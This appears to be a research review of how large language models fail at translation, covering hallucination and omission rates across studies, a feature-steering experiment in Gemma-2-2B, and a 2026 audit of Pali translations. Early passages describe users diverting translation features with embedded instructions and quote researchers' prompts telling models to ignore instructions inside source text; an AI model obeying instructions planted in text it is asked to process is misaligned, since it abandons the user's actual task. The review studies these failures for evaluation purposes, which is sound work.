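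These results come from deliberate attempts to mislead the systems, and the models are now old. They still show that general LLMs were much more easily diverted than LLMs trained further to translate, even though both translated plain questions about equally well.

Later evidence consists of individual cases. In February 2026, users found that Google Translate sometimes chatted with them instead of translating. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that the question "What is your purpose?" produced an answer about the service. This happened only in the newer, AI-based Advanced mode, not the older Classic mode, and apparently only for some languages. Google had not commented at the time. The users wrote their questions in the target language, alongside text to translate, which people rarely do in normal use.

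The Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, had a similar problem a year earlier. It added an LLM-based translation feature in January 2025, days after a wave of English-speaking users joined because of a possible TikTok ban in the United States. In *Machine Translation in the Wild*, Sui He (2026) studied 6,723 user comments on the launch. A few users typed instructions instead of text to translate, and the feature responded much like a chatbot until the platform restricted this.

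Other users tested the feature with codes. It correctly decoded a series of numbers, written in the standard computer code for letters, as "I LOVE YOU". It also turned a row of nine black and white circles into a Chinese saying about a single spark starting a prairie fire. Unless those users shared a code in which the circles mean that, the feature made the saying up, much as Google Translate once made prophecies out of repeated syllables. Such results often delighted users. As Sui He points out, they already knew what the coded messages should mean, whereas people who rely on a translation of ordinary language often can't check it.

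Researchers still take precautions against models answering the source text instead of translating it. *MDER-DR* (2026), a paper on question answering, includes a translation prompt that tells the model in capital letters not to answer the question. The prompt in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tells the model to treat the source strictly as plain text and ignore any instructions in it. These warnings suggest that researchers expect the problem, but they don't show how often it would occur without them.

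### A feature that starts the translation

If these failures begin with the model not recognising its task, something inside it should differ between prompts it translates and prompts it doesn't. *Finding the Translation Switch* looked for this difference in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The unmodified model often failed to translate English text, sometimes replying conversationally, elaborating on the topic, or continuing the English source instead.

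The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts the numbers inside one layer of a model into a much longer list of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each corresponds to a single concept. In each layer, the researchers converted the 2,304 numbers for each token into 16,384 features.

To find the features involved in starting a translation, the researchers gave the model 98 English sentences to translate into Chinese. They checked three places in each prompt: the end of the source text, the name of the target language, and the end of the whole prompt. They kept a feature if it was active in at least one of these places for at least 60% of the sentences. This left 1,004 candidates, but many could have been active for reasons unrelated to translation.

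The researchers next measured what each candidate feature did by forcing it to a high value and recording how the layer's numbers changed. They repeated this for different inputs and kept only the 45 features that pushed the numbers in nearly the same direction as one another.

They then doubled the activation of one of these features, from layer 12, while the model translated about 900 test sentences into each of four languages. Another LLM judged which outputs were failures.

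| From English into | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% |

The feature reduced failures in all four languages, although the researchers had found it using only Chinese, so it seems to help start translation in general. Switching off the most consistent features in layer 25 raised the failure rate for translation into Chinese by 48 percentage points. Switching off features that had failed the consistency test made little difference, so the damage did not come simply from interfering with the model.

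Amplifying the feature also made the model more likely to begin with a label such as "Translation:". In Arabic, the share of outputs with such a label rose from 46.4% to 77.1%. The researchers think that writing the label commits the model to translating. Such a label counts as a partially detached overgeneration in Vasileva and Sim's classification, so the change reduced serious failures partly by encouraging a minor one that software can easily remove.

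More than half of the failures remained in every language, so either doubling one feature was not enough or many failures had other causes. The original failure rates are also unusually high because the model is so small. Gemma-2-9B-IT, a larger model from the same family, failed on 12.5% of the Chinese translations. Ordinary further training on 20,000 random sentence pairs reduced the smaller model's rate from 19.2% to 3.6%. The smaller model could probably handle Chinese well enough already and mainly needed to learn what task the prompt described.

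### Should these failures count as hallucinations?

Many of these outputs can reasonably be treated as failures to follow instructions. A refusal to translate a swear word is not a misreading of the sentence, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for the author's words. The remedy can also differ. Briakou and colleagues found that asking for the translation "and nothing else" worked quite well against comments, though they doubted that such measures would prevent refusals. A similar request might not stop a model from adding "breathtaking", because the model produces that word as part of the translation.

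The case is weaker for answers and continuations. If a model answers a question in fluent Spanish instead of translating it, a Spanish reader can't tell that the source was a question. The model failed to follow instructions, but the reader sees a statement that the source doesn't support. Small additions are hallucinations in the ordinary sense, because the model translated the text and added something of its own.

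*Finding the Translation Switch* defines hallucination broadly enough to include all of these, as well as untranslated text and output in the wrong language, so its rate of 19.2% is not comparable with rates that include only content unrelated to the source. Suppose a model translates 1,000 sentences, refuses 20 more, adds a comment to 30 of its translations and invents a detail in 5 others. Its hallucination rate is about 5.4% if all of these count and about 0.5% if only the invented details do.

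How evaluators treat refusals and comments can also change which model looks best. Professional annotators in WMT 2024 marked them inconsistently, as additions, omissions or "non-translation", with penalties ranging from 5 to 25 points. For English–German, Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average penalty of 2.20, compared with 1.58 for GPT-4. When Briakou and colleagues removed every segment that had led any model to refuse or comment, Gemini's penalty fell to 1.36, below GPT-4's, which barely changed at 1.59. Removing those segments gives a better measure of the translations a model does produce, but it leaves every refusal out of the score.

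Evaluations are more informative when they report separate figures for outputs with no usable translation, for text around a translation, and for unsupported content within it. The benchmark HalloMTBench makes a related distinction between departures from the instruction and departures from the source. Nishimwe and colleagues used software to extract translations from the surrounding comments and identify refusals before scoring.

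Extra text is not always a fault. Xiaohongshu's feature explained internet slang as well as translating it, according to TechNode's *Xiaohongshu rolls out AI-powered translation feature, likely using GPT-4* (2025). Sheets (2026), in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, announced that Google Translate would offer alternative translations with tips on when to use each one. Gemini 1.5 Pro had lost points for much the same behaviour in 2024. An app can show the alternatives beside the translation, but a program that writes the model's whole output into a subtitle file would put them on the screen.

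## How often do large language models invent content when they translate?

In tests on ordinary sentences in widely used languages, LLM translators hallucinated badly in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, and in about 1 in 10,000 for some languages. Other published rates for similar models are much higher, from 33% to 84%, because they come from sentences on which some model had already failed.

### ChatGPT and the older translators in 2023

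*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 100 translation directions. It compares ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with four encoder-decoder translation models that each handle 100 languages. Three are Meta's M2M-100 models, with 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters. The fourth, SMaLL100, has 330 million parameters and was distilled from the largest M2M-100 model. The journal version adds GPT-4.

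The first experiment measured hallucinations under perturbation. The researchers made the same three kinds of change as Xu and colleagues (misspellings, altered capitals and an added token), this time to English sentences from Wikipedia. Each system translated the original and altered sentences into 31 languages. The researchers scored the results with spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that allows fairer comparisons across languages, and adapted the two thresholds of earlier perturbation tests:

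- Every system's translation of the original sentence had to score above 9 out of 100. Of the sentences that passed, the researchers kept the fifth with the highest average scores.
- A translation of the altered sentence counted as a hallucination if it scored below 3.

A fall from 35 to 2 after a misspelling would therefore count, but a fall from 35 to 12 would not. A fall from 7 to 0 would not count either, because the first translation was already too poor.

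| System | Low-resource (7 languages) | Medium-resource (19) | High-resource (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| M2M, 418 million | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0% |

ChatGPT had the lowest rate in the low-resource languages and the highest in the middle group, where it failed at least once in 10 of the 19 languages. But these differences come from very few failures. The Wikipedia collection has about 2,000 sentences, so at most about 400 could qualify for each language. With three kinds of alteration, one failure would give a rate of about 0.08%, which was also ChatGPT's median rate in both groups.

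The first threshold removes sentences that any of the systems translated badly to begin with, so a system's rate also depends partly on which other systems are compared, as the journal version points out.

A score below 3 can also have several causes. ChatGPT mostly failed by writing in the wrong language, adding extra text or failing to translate, as when it claimed that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. None of these failures were oscillatory, and nearly all disappeared when the researchers sampled another translation from the model. People who checked more than 200 translations found that over 85% of the detected hallucinations contained content detached from the source.

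GPT-4 hallucinated less than the other systems in low-resource languages, though both GPT models failed more often in medium-resource languages. The GPT models may have been trained on the Wikipedia sentences, so Guerreiro and colleagues repeated the test on WMT texts from 2022, which were newer than the models' training data. The trends were largely the same.

### Unaltered text in the same study

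The second experiment looked for natural hallucinations only in the four encoder-decoder translators, because one of its detectors needed access to a model's internal values, which OpenAI does not provide for the GPT models. This detector measured how much the source contributed to each prediction and flagged translations with an extremely low source contribution. A second detector flagged oscillation if the most repeated four-word sequence in the output occurred at least two more times than the most repeated one in the source.

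The table gives average rates for 64 directions into and out of English.

| System | Low-resource (16 directions) | Medium-resource (38) | High-resource (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 2.35% | 0.055% | 0.005% |
| M2M, 418 million | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0% |

A few very bad directions pushed up the low-resource averages. For the largest model, the median was 2.19%, about a fifth of the average. All four systems hallucinated more when translating out of English than into it. The largest model's average rates were 3.2% out of English and 2.5% into it, and the smallest M2M model's were 6.2% and 1.8%. The pattern by resource level was similar in the 25 directions that did not involve English. The 1.2-billion-parameter model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian into Armenian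 and from Afrikaans into Zulu, two directions for which it had seen few or no examples.

More than 1 in 8 hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic words, and different models produced the same toxic text for many unrelated sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact copies of this text in the web data used to build the models' training set. Some of SMaLL100's toxic text came from the model it was distilled from.

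SMaLL100 was the smallest system but hallucinated far less than the others in low-resource languages. Its training gave every language pair equal weight, and its decoder has 3 layers instead of 12, which may make it rely more on the encoder. Its hallucination rate was only weakly related to its COMET score, a measure of translation quality, so fewer hallucinations did not necessarily mean better translations. The two were strongly related in the M2M models.

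Medical text did not raise hallucination rates. Guerreiro and colleagues compared Wikipedia sentences with texts about COVID-19 in 18 translation directions. In low-resource languages, the largest model's rate was 1.0% on Wikipedia and 0.6% on the medical texts. Müller and colleagues had found a much higher rate, 35%, for a system trained only on medical documents. The M2M models probably did better because they had trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web, so few subjects were entirely new to them.

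The best dedicated translation systems of 2023 therefore already had hallucination rates near zero on ordinary text in high-resource languages. A low rate for an LLM in those languages is not in itself an improvement. The study also can't show whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 hallucinated more or less than the older systems on unaltered text.

### A language model on ordinary news

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, counted failures in an LLM translator on unaltered text. They used ALMA-7B-R, a version of Llama 2 with extensive further training in translation. After filtering out damaged text, they had it translate about half a million randomly sampled English news sentences into each of five languages.

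Software scored how close each translation was in meaning to its source, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for equivalent. Translations that scored 2.5 or lower counted as hallucinations. Native speakers checked the flagged translations in two languages and found severe errors in 97% of those in Chinese and 87% of those in German.

| From English into | Hallucinations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| German | 39 | 0.01% |
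| Czech | 179 | 0.04% |
| Russian | 196 | 0.04% |
| Icelandic | 388 | 0.08% |
| Chinese | 2,192 | 0.46% |

The threshold is low enough that an otherwise correct sentence with one invented adjective would normally pass. The rates therefore cover only severe departures from the source, and the rate for all invented content must be higher. The source sentences that failed varied by language, and quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals made failure more likely.

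Tang and colleagues describe LLM translators as more prone to hallucination than older systems, but rates for a single LLM can't establish that. The LLM's rates for the four European languages are close to the 0.034% of the largest M2M model in medium-resource directions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and detectors.

### HalloMTBench

In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger search on four commercial models: Qwen3-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They built a benchmark, HalloMTBench, from the models' failures. For each of 11 target languages that have plenty of training data, they drew 370,000 English texts, mostly sentences, from WMT 2024 materials and a large web collection.

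Each model translated all 4.07 million texts, which gave about 16.3 million outputs. Three other LLMs acted as judges, and an output went forward if at least two of them labelled it a hallucination. Five professional linguists then checked the candidates and sorted the confirmed ones into four types:

- untranslated text
- the wrong target language
- an extraneous addition
- repetition

They confirmed 5,435 cases, or about 0.03% of the outputs. That is roughly 1 in 3,000.

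The true rate is probably higher, because the linguists saw only the cases that the judges sent them. Under the judges' instructions, an addition also had to contain specific factual information that the source lacks. One confirmed case was a Chinese translation in which a person had bought a TV box on Tmall, an online marketplace not mentioned in the English source. Adding the word "breathtaking" to a description of a sea view would probably not have counted. Omission is not among the four types, so a translation that left out half of its source could be counted as faithful.

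Wu and colleagues checked the judges against the linguists by having the judges label the 5,435 cases again. The judges agreed with the linguists on 93.7% of the additions and at least 99.8% of the other types. But the same three models had originally selected these cases, so high agreement was to be expected, and it does not show how many hallucinations the judges had missed.

Some of the confirmed cases may also not be errors. The paper's example of a wrong language is a translation of "Small arms", followed by two dates, that should have been in Japanese but that the linguists labelled Chinese. Both languages use all of its characters, though, and the first four, 小型武器, are also a standard Japanese term for small arms, so a Japanese reader could accept the whole line. Japanese accounts for 784 of the 5,435 cases, and the paper describes Chinese output as a particularly common error in translations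 into Japanese, so the count for Japanese may be somewhat too high.

### Short texts, long texts and languages

The hallucination rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts of under 50 characters. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and then rose steadily with length. Wu and colleagues suggest that short texts give a model too little context and that models lose track of the source in long ones, but they did not test either explanation. The first explanation fits the finding by Briakou and colleagues that models add comments mostly to short texts without context. The language of short texts is also the hardest to identify, which may have produced some false alarms.

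The 0.24% is not directly comparable with the average of 0.03% because the paper does not specify whether the rates by length count outputs or source texts. Each source text has four outputs, so if every confirmed case came from a different source text, the average per source text would be 0.13%.

Translations into Portuguese had the most cases (1,025), followed by Japanese and then Vietnamese (698), while Chinese had 51. Each language had about 1.48 million outputs, so the rates were about 0.07% for Portuguese and 0.003% for Chinese. In *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, the trade publication Slator repeated the researchers' warning that testing only a few languages can give too optimistic a picture. The choice of model matters just as much, since Chinese had by far the highest rate of the five languages Tang and colleagues tested with ALMA.

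The types of error varied between models. Output in the wrong language made up 69.2% of GPT-4o mini's hallucinations and 66.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, while 68.8% of Qwen3-Max's were additions. Models tended to confuse related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, or languages with a shared script. Translating into Spanish instead of Portuguese is a serious failure, but the translation may contain no invented content. For two of the four models, most of what HalloMTBench counts as hallucination is therefore wrong-language output rather than invention.

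### Where the rates above 33% come from

Wu and colleagues next had 17 LLMs translate the source texts of the 5,435 cases. The same three judges labelled the translations, but this time linguists did not check the labels. GPT-4o mini had the lowest hallucination rate, 33.2%. Most of the others were below 58%, and Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, reached 84.0%.

These rates apply only to texts that had already caused a failure. Suppose a model fails on 30 of 100,000 sentences, and on a second attempt fails again on 10 of those 30. Its failure rate is 0.03% on the full set and 33% on the selected sentences. A user translating ordinary text would see a rate close to 0.03%.

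The retest still helps show which texts are difficult. Thirteen of the 17 models were not used to produce the original failures, and they also failed on at least a third of the texts, so models share many weak points. A control group of random sentences, translated by the same 17 models and labelled by the same judges, would make the results easier to interpret by showing how often the judges wrongly flag ordinary translations.

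The ranking of the models needs similar care. The test texts came from failures by four of the models, which put those that had supplied many cases at a disadvantage. All three judges were also among the models ranked, and two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, came second and third, within half a percentage point of GPT-4o mini. A judge may miss the kind of error it makes itself, and a vote among three only reduces this risk. All 17 models received the same prompt, which may have suited general assistants better than a specialised translator like Seed-X.

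In the same paper, leading LLMs had hallucination rates near zero on older benchmarks, including HalOmi, which contain the failures of encoder-decoder translators. Wu and colleagues conclude that those benchmarks are obsolete. But both the old and the new collections consist of texts that made some earlier system fail, and the LLMs failed often only on the texts that had made other LLMs fail. A hallucination rate on selected text therefore depends heavily on which systems' failures the researchers collected.

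### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. Earlier work found that these models sometimes mix languages in their reasoning. Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also makes output in the wrong language more common in translation.

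The paper's evidence is one pair of related models and one further example. DeepSeek-V3 had trouble with Arabic, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model its developer built from it, had a wrong-language figure of 87.9% for Vietnamese. Qwen3-Max, which the paper also describes as tuned by reinforcement learning, had figures of 85.7% for Russian and 83.3% for Arabic, but the paper includes no version without that training. All these results come from the selected texts.

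Comparing one pair of models can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences between them. The original 16.3 million translations also fit the claim poorly. Additions made up most of Qwen3-Max's errors, and the main problem for GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, was output in the wrong language. These are shares of each model's errors, not error rates, and Qwen3-Max did confuse Romance languages more than the others, so the evidence is mixed. A more convincing test would compare several models on the same random sentences before and after reinforcement learning.

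Reinforcement learning does not prevent good translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, was the best system in the human evaluation at WMT 2025, coming first among the systems in 14 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

### Additions in human evaluations

In the 2025 WMT translation competition, professional translators marked errors in the output, but for most languages their annotations can't be used to calculate how often systems invented content. The translators labeled each error as minor or major without recording its type, so an invented sentence and a badly chosen verb could each be counted as one major error. They recorded error types for two pairs, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese.

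The totals for all errors varied widely. On average, annotators marked 1.0 minor and 0.2 major errors per segment in translations from English into Japanese, and 3.2 and 1.7 into Icelandic. Segments were long, typically about 100 words or more. The organisers also made the test difficult on purpose. For news, social media and speech, they used software to predict translation difficulty from the source text and kept the documents it rated hardest. For human evaluation, they then chose the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. An error rate from this test would again be measured on selected text.

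The test is also too small to measure rare failures. Its English part had about 3,250 sentences, and annotators evaluated roughly half of them. At the HalloMTBench rate of 1 in 3,000, they would find about one hallucination for every two systems, although difficult texts might produce more.

Output in the wrong language was easier to count, because software could check every output. Kocmi and colleagues looked for systems in which more than 10% of the outputs for a language appeared to be in a different language. Serbian in Latin script had the most such systems, 13, but many were false alarms. The software correctly identified the same text as Serbian when the researchers converted it to Cyrillic. The problem was more substantial for Marathi, where some outputs were partly or mainly in Hindi. Several models also copied large parts of the English source, notably CommandR7B and EuroLLM-9B,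 both fairly small.

A newer dataset, *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), records hallucinations in more detail. Professional translators annotated 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 per pair. They marked the exact words affected, so users can distinguish one invented word from a wholly unrelated sentence. The dataset is about 65 times the size of HalloMTBench. Chatterjee and colleagues designed it for developing and testing hallucination detectors, and split it into training, development and test sets. The share of hallucinations in the dataset matches the rate in everyday use only if its samples are typical of everyday translations.

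### Models released in 2026

The newest results concern overall quality. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) introduces a new procedure for human evaluation and reports that machine translation now surpasses human reference translations in accuracy. Accuracy covers mistranslations and omissions as well as additions, so a system could surpass the references by mistranslating less while adding as much as before.

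Two other papers used software to score translations of the WMT 2026 test set. In one of them, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), GPT 5.5 consistently ranked near the top, and small open models such as Qwen 3.5-9b ranked near the bottom. Translations that people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, while drafts that people had corrected averaged 1.3. This ranking came before the official human evaluation, and people may judge the systems differently.

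*North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from Cohere, reports that the best systems have mostly "solved" an older test set, WMT24++, and that the 2026 set is much harder. The evaluation used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge adequacy and fluency separately. Invented details, omissions and mistranslations should all lower the adequacy score, so the score alone does not show how often a model invents content.

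None of these results measures how often models invent content, but they make it likely that the best models of 2026 do so less than the models Wu and colleagues tested, at least in widely used languages. Confirming this would take a very large sample of ordinary text. If a model invented content in 1 of every 3,000 sentences, a sample of 30,000 would contain only about ten cases, too few to tell reliably whether a new model had halved the rate.

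## Do large language models still leave source content out?

Large language models still leave source content out, and how much they omit depends heavily on the length of the text. Most of the recent models seldom drop anything large from a sentence or short passage. In a document of several thousand words, they can omit sentences or whole paragraphs, and some return a summary instead of a translation.

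Small omissions are hard to count in texts of any length. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* puts omissions in a separate group of errors because readers can see when a passage is still in the source language but cannot tell when information is missing. Under its guidelines, not every omission counts as an error, so the total depends on which omissions annotators notice and which they consider acceptable.

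### Single words and long sentences

The 2024 repeat of Koehn and Knowles's six tests, *Salute the Classic*, included their count of deleted words. It compared three German–English systems:

- an encoder-decoder translator trained on 10 million sentence pairs
- a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained further on 100,000 pairs
- a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, trained further on 10,000 pairs

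A German word counts as deleted if nothing in the English output corresponds to it. The table gives deletion rates for 5 of the 19 groups of words. Words are grouped by how often they occur, apparently in the translation data, so the groups don't reflect the other German text Llama 2 had already been trained on.

| Occurrences of the word | Different words in the group | Encoder-decoder | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
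|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8.25% | 6.57% | 12.01% |
| 3–4 | 28 | 8.70% | 13.46% | 9.62% |
| 9–16 | 46 | 4.44% | 6.25% | 14.58% |
| 33–64 | 82 | 18.28% | 3.98% | 8.52% |
| 64,000 or more | 2,658 | 12.09% | 4.59% | 4.66% |

*Salute the Classic* concludes that LLM translators translate rare words poorly and omit some of them, citing an omission rate of 13.46% for words that occur three or four times. For example, the smaller Llama 2 model failed to translate "blätterlos" ("leafless"), while the encoder-decoder translator translated it as "leaflessly".

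The full results support this conclusion only weakly for the smaller model. It deleted more words than the encoder-decoder translator in 2 of the 19 groups. One of those groups contains only 28 different words, so one or two words could account for the gap. The evidence is stronger for the larger model, which had the higher deletion rate in five of the six groups of words that occur up to 16 times. But it was trained on a tenth as many pairs as the smaller model, so its size may not be the reason.

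Both Llama 2 models deleted the most common words less than half as often as the encoder-decoder translator did. These words make up most of any text, so the LLMs probably deleted fewer words overall. Some of the deletions are probably harmless, as in Koehn and Knowles's count.

Early neural systems handled long sentences poorly, and their output became too short. On sentences of 10 to 80 words in the 2024 test, the smaller Llama 2 model had higher BLEU scores than an encoder-decoder translator trained on 20 million pairs. The gap was much wider on documents of more than 500 words, the longest of which had 582. Llama 2 scored 38.4 on these, while the encoder-decoder translator's score fell to 0.4. BLEU penalises output that is shorter than the reference, so a model that dropped half of each document could not have scored 38.4, although one that dropped an occasional phrase might have.

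Both systems were trained to translate using single sentences, so the translation data can't explain why only Llama 2 could handle documents. Llama 2 had probably learned to handle longer texts in its earlier training.

### Short passages

Professional annotators marked omissions in the WMT 2024 competition, in which LLM-based systems performed best. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) converted their annotations into shares of text. Omissions accounted for 0.2% of the characters in one language pair (3,230 translated documents) and 1.1% in another (2,940), or at most a couple of words per 1,000 characters. These averages combine strong and weak systems, and a few translations could still have lost whole clauses.

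Omission was also one of the rarer errors in a much harder test. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) examined how eight models translated culture-specific material from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel. The models included OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. For every model, less than 5.4% of the translations were classed as omissions, and less than 7% as undertranslations, which convey only part of the meaning.

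Mistranslation was much more common than omission, affecting between 25% and 36% of the translations by the three best models and 52.7% of those by DeepSeek-R1. When a model can't interpret an allusion, it apparently tends to mistranslate it rather than skip it. An omission rate of up to 5% is not negligible, but the material was unusually difficult, and the rate would probably be lower on ordinary prose.

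### An audit of four models in May 2026

The most detailed recent count concerns Pali, the ancient language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four LLMs (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each translate 1,700 passages into English. Half of the passages had 34 words or fewer.

Every passage has three respected human translations, by Bhikkhu Sujato, Thanissaro Bhikkhu and Bhikkhu Bodhi, which often differ in wording and interpretation. Comparing a machine translation with only one of them could make a legitimate choice look like an error, so Metzger and colleagues measured how far each machine translation was from all three, relative to how far the three were from one another.

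Software first converted each English text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The measure, called normalised drift, is:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\lVert c - m \rVert}{\frac{1}{3}\left(\lVert r_1 - m \rVert + \lVert r_2 - m \rVert + \lVert r_3 - m \rVert\right)}$$

$c$ is the embedding of the machine translation, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the embeddings of the human translations, and $m$ is the average of the human translations' embeddings. The double bars denote the distance between two embeddings. If the human translations are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 away from their average, the denominator is 0.25. A machine translation at a distance of 0.50 then has a drift of 2, meaning it is twice as far from that average as a typical human translation.

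High drift is a reason to check a translation, but it does not prove the translation is wrong. One compact translation of a verse about begging for alms had a drift of 4.67, and both the human adjudicator and the judges accepted it.

Of the 6,800 machine translations, 1,203 had a drift above 1.5. Three other LLMs (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview) judged each of these without being told which model had produced it. Each judge received the Pali text and the three human translations, and classified the machine translation as a valid variation, a minor error or a major error. An error was major if it would seriously mislead a reader who had only that translation. The panel's verdict was a major error when at least two judges chose "major".

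The panel found 169 major errors, and the largest category was omission or truncation, with 52. Metzger and colleagues concluded that anyone checking such translations should be especially careful to check that they are complete, although 48 of those 52 errors were in Grok's translations.

| Model | Translations judged | Share with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 224 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 257 | 7.0% |
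| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 302 | 8.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 420 | 27.6% |

The panel found a major omission in about 2.8% of Grok's 1,700 translations, and in 4 of the 5,100 by the other three models combined, or about 1 in 1,300. Those three models made more major errors of other kinds, including 16 in religious terms, 12 about who did what to whom, and 7 additions.

Passage difficulty doesn't seem to explain the errors. The panel found major errors in translations of 150 passages, but for 132 of those passages, it found them in only one model's translation. This evidence is incomplete because many of the other models' translations of those passages had low drift, so the panel never judged them.

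Average length would not have revealed Grok's omissions either, because a model can be wordy in most passages and still leave content out of others. Grok's translations were on average about 6% longer than the human ones, while Gemini's were about 6% shorter.

### How far the audit's figures can be trusted

The omission counts are minimums, because the panel judged only translations with high drift. Omitting a short phrase may barely change an embedding, so the drift measure is best at finding large omissions. One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, also checked 300 translations, and 3 of the 200 with a drift below 1.5 had major errors. The rate was 1% for drifts below 1 and 2% for drifts between 1 and 1.5, so the 5,597 translations the panel did not judge might contain another 55 to 110 major errors. The sample was too small to show how many of these would be omissions.

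The judges also made mistakes. In the 300 translations the researcher had checked, the panel found two thirds of the major errors, and a third of the errors it called major were not. It found only about half of all errors, so its count of minor omissions would be even less reliable.

The way the researchers ran the models may have affected Grok's result. Each request contained about 3,000 tokens of Pali, or roughly 15 passages, and the model had to return all the translations in one structured reply. A model might shorten or skip a passage in a long list that it would translate fully if given that passage alone. The researchers didn't test the passages individually, so their results can't separate a weakness in translation from a weakness in handling batches. They also turned reasoning off, except for Gemini, where they set it to the minimum, and a model that reasons first might check its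 work for gaps.

Pali texts also raise an unusual problem about what counts as an omission. The scriptures repeat many formulas and often abbreviate them, much as a songbook prints a chorus only once. The panel recorded 71 errors (60 minor and 11 major) in which a model mishandled such an abbreviation, and it counted them separately from omissions. A translation that keeps the abbreviation omits nothing on the page, but it gives readers less than a human translation that restores the missing words. The human translators could use the surrounding text, while the LLMs had to treat each passage separately.

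These results show that models released at around the same time can differ greatly. They are for an ancient language with little translated text, so they don't establish how often the same models omit content from, say, German news.

### Whole documents

The organisers of WMT 2025 asked each general LLM to translate whole documents at once. If a model's translation was incomplete or had different paragraph breaks from the source, they had it translate the paragraphs separately. Kocmi and colleagues report how much of the test data each model translated as whole documents.

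| Model | Share translated as whole documents |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% |
| Command A | 70.6% |
| Claude 4 | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% |

Most of these documents were fairly short. The English material included two story chapters of about 5,000 words each, but documents in every other category averaged under 1,000 words.

The remaining shares don't measure how often the models omitted content, because a model could fail by merging two paragraphs without losing a word, or pass despite dropping a sentence from the middle of a paragraph. Translating the paragraphs separately also fixed most of the problems before anyone evaluated the output, so the competition's quality scores are weak evidence of what the models would have omitted when translating a whole document.

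In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured missing sentences more directly. Software splits the source and the translation into sentences and pairs those with similar meanings, allowing for sentences the translator has merged or divided. An unmatched source sentence is probably missing from the translation, and an unmatched output sentence is probably an addition.

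The method depends on a setting that controls how readily the software leaves a sentence unpaired. If the software does this too rarely, it pairs unrelated sentences and misses the omission, but if it does this too often, it separates good translations from their sources. Wang and colleagues start with a setting that leaves few sentences unpaired and relax it in small steps until the number of unpaired sentences suddenly jumps, then go back one step.

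They tested this on translations from WMT 2024. In unaltered translations, the method reported a missing partner in 0.7% of pairings, when the correct figure was zero. After they deleted sentences from the translations to make the correct figure 10%, it reported 5.8%. When they instead deleted sentences from the source, so that the translations appeared to contain additions, it reported 11.2%. The method therefore finds only a little over half of omitted sentences but nearly all added ones.

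Wang and colleagues then had seven open models translate a Chinese book into English in pieces of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The models were two versions each of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, and EuroLLM-9B. For most of them, quality fell sharply at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the share of unpaired sentences rose. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM summarised the text in English instead of translating it. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, whose results were much steadier and improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens.

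The test used one book and counted missing and added sentences together, so it doesn't give a separate omission rate. EuroLLM can generate at most 4,000 tokens and most of the other models 8,000, so some of the longest translations may have been cut off by these limits. The models are also fairly small or old by current standards.

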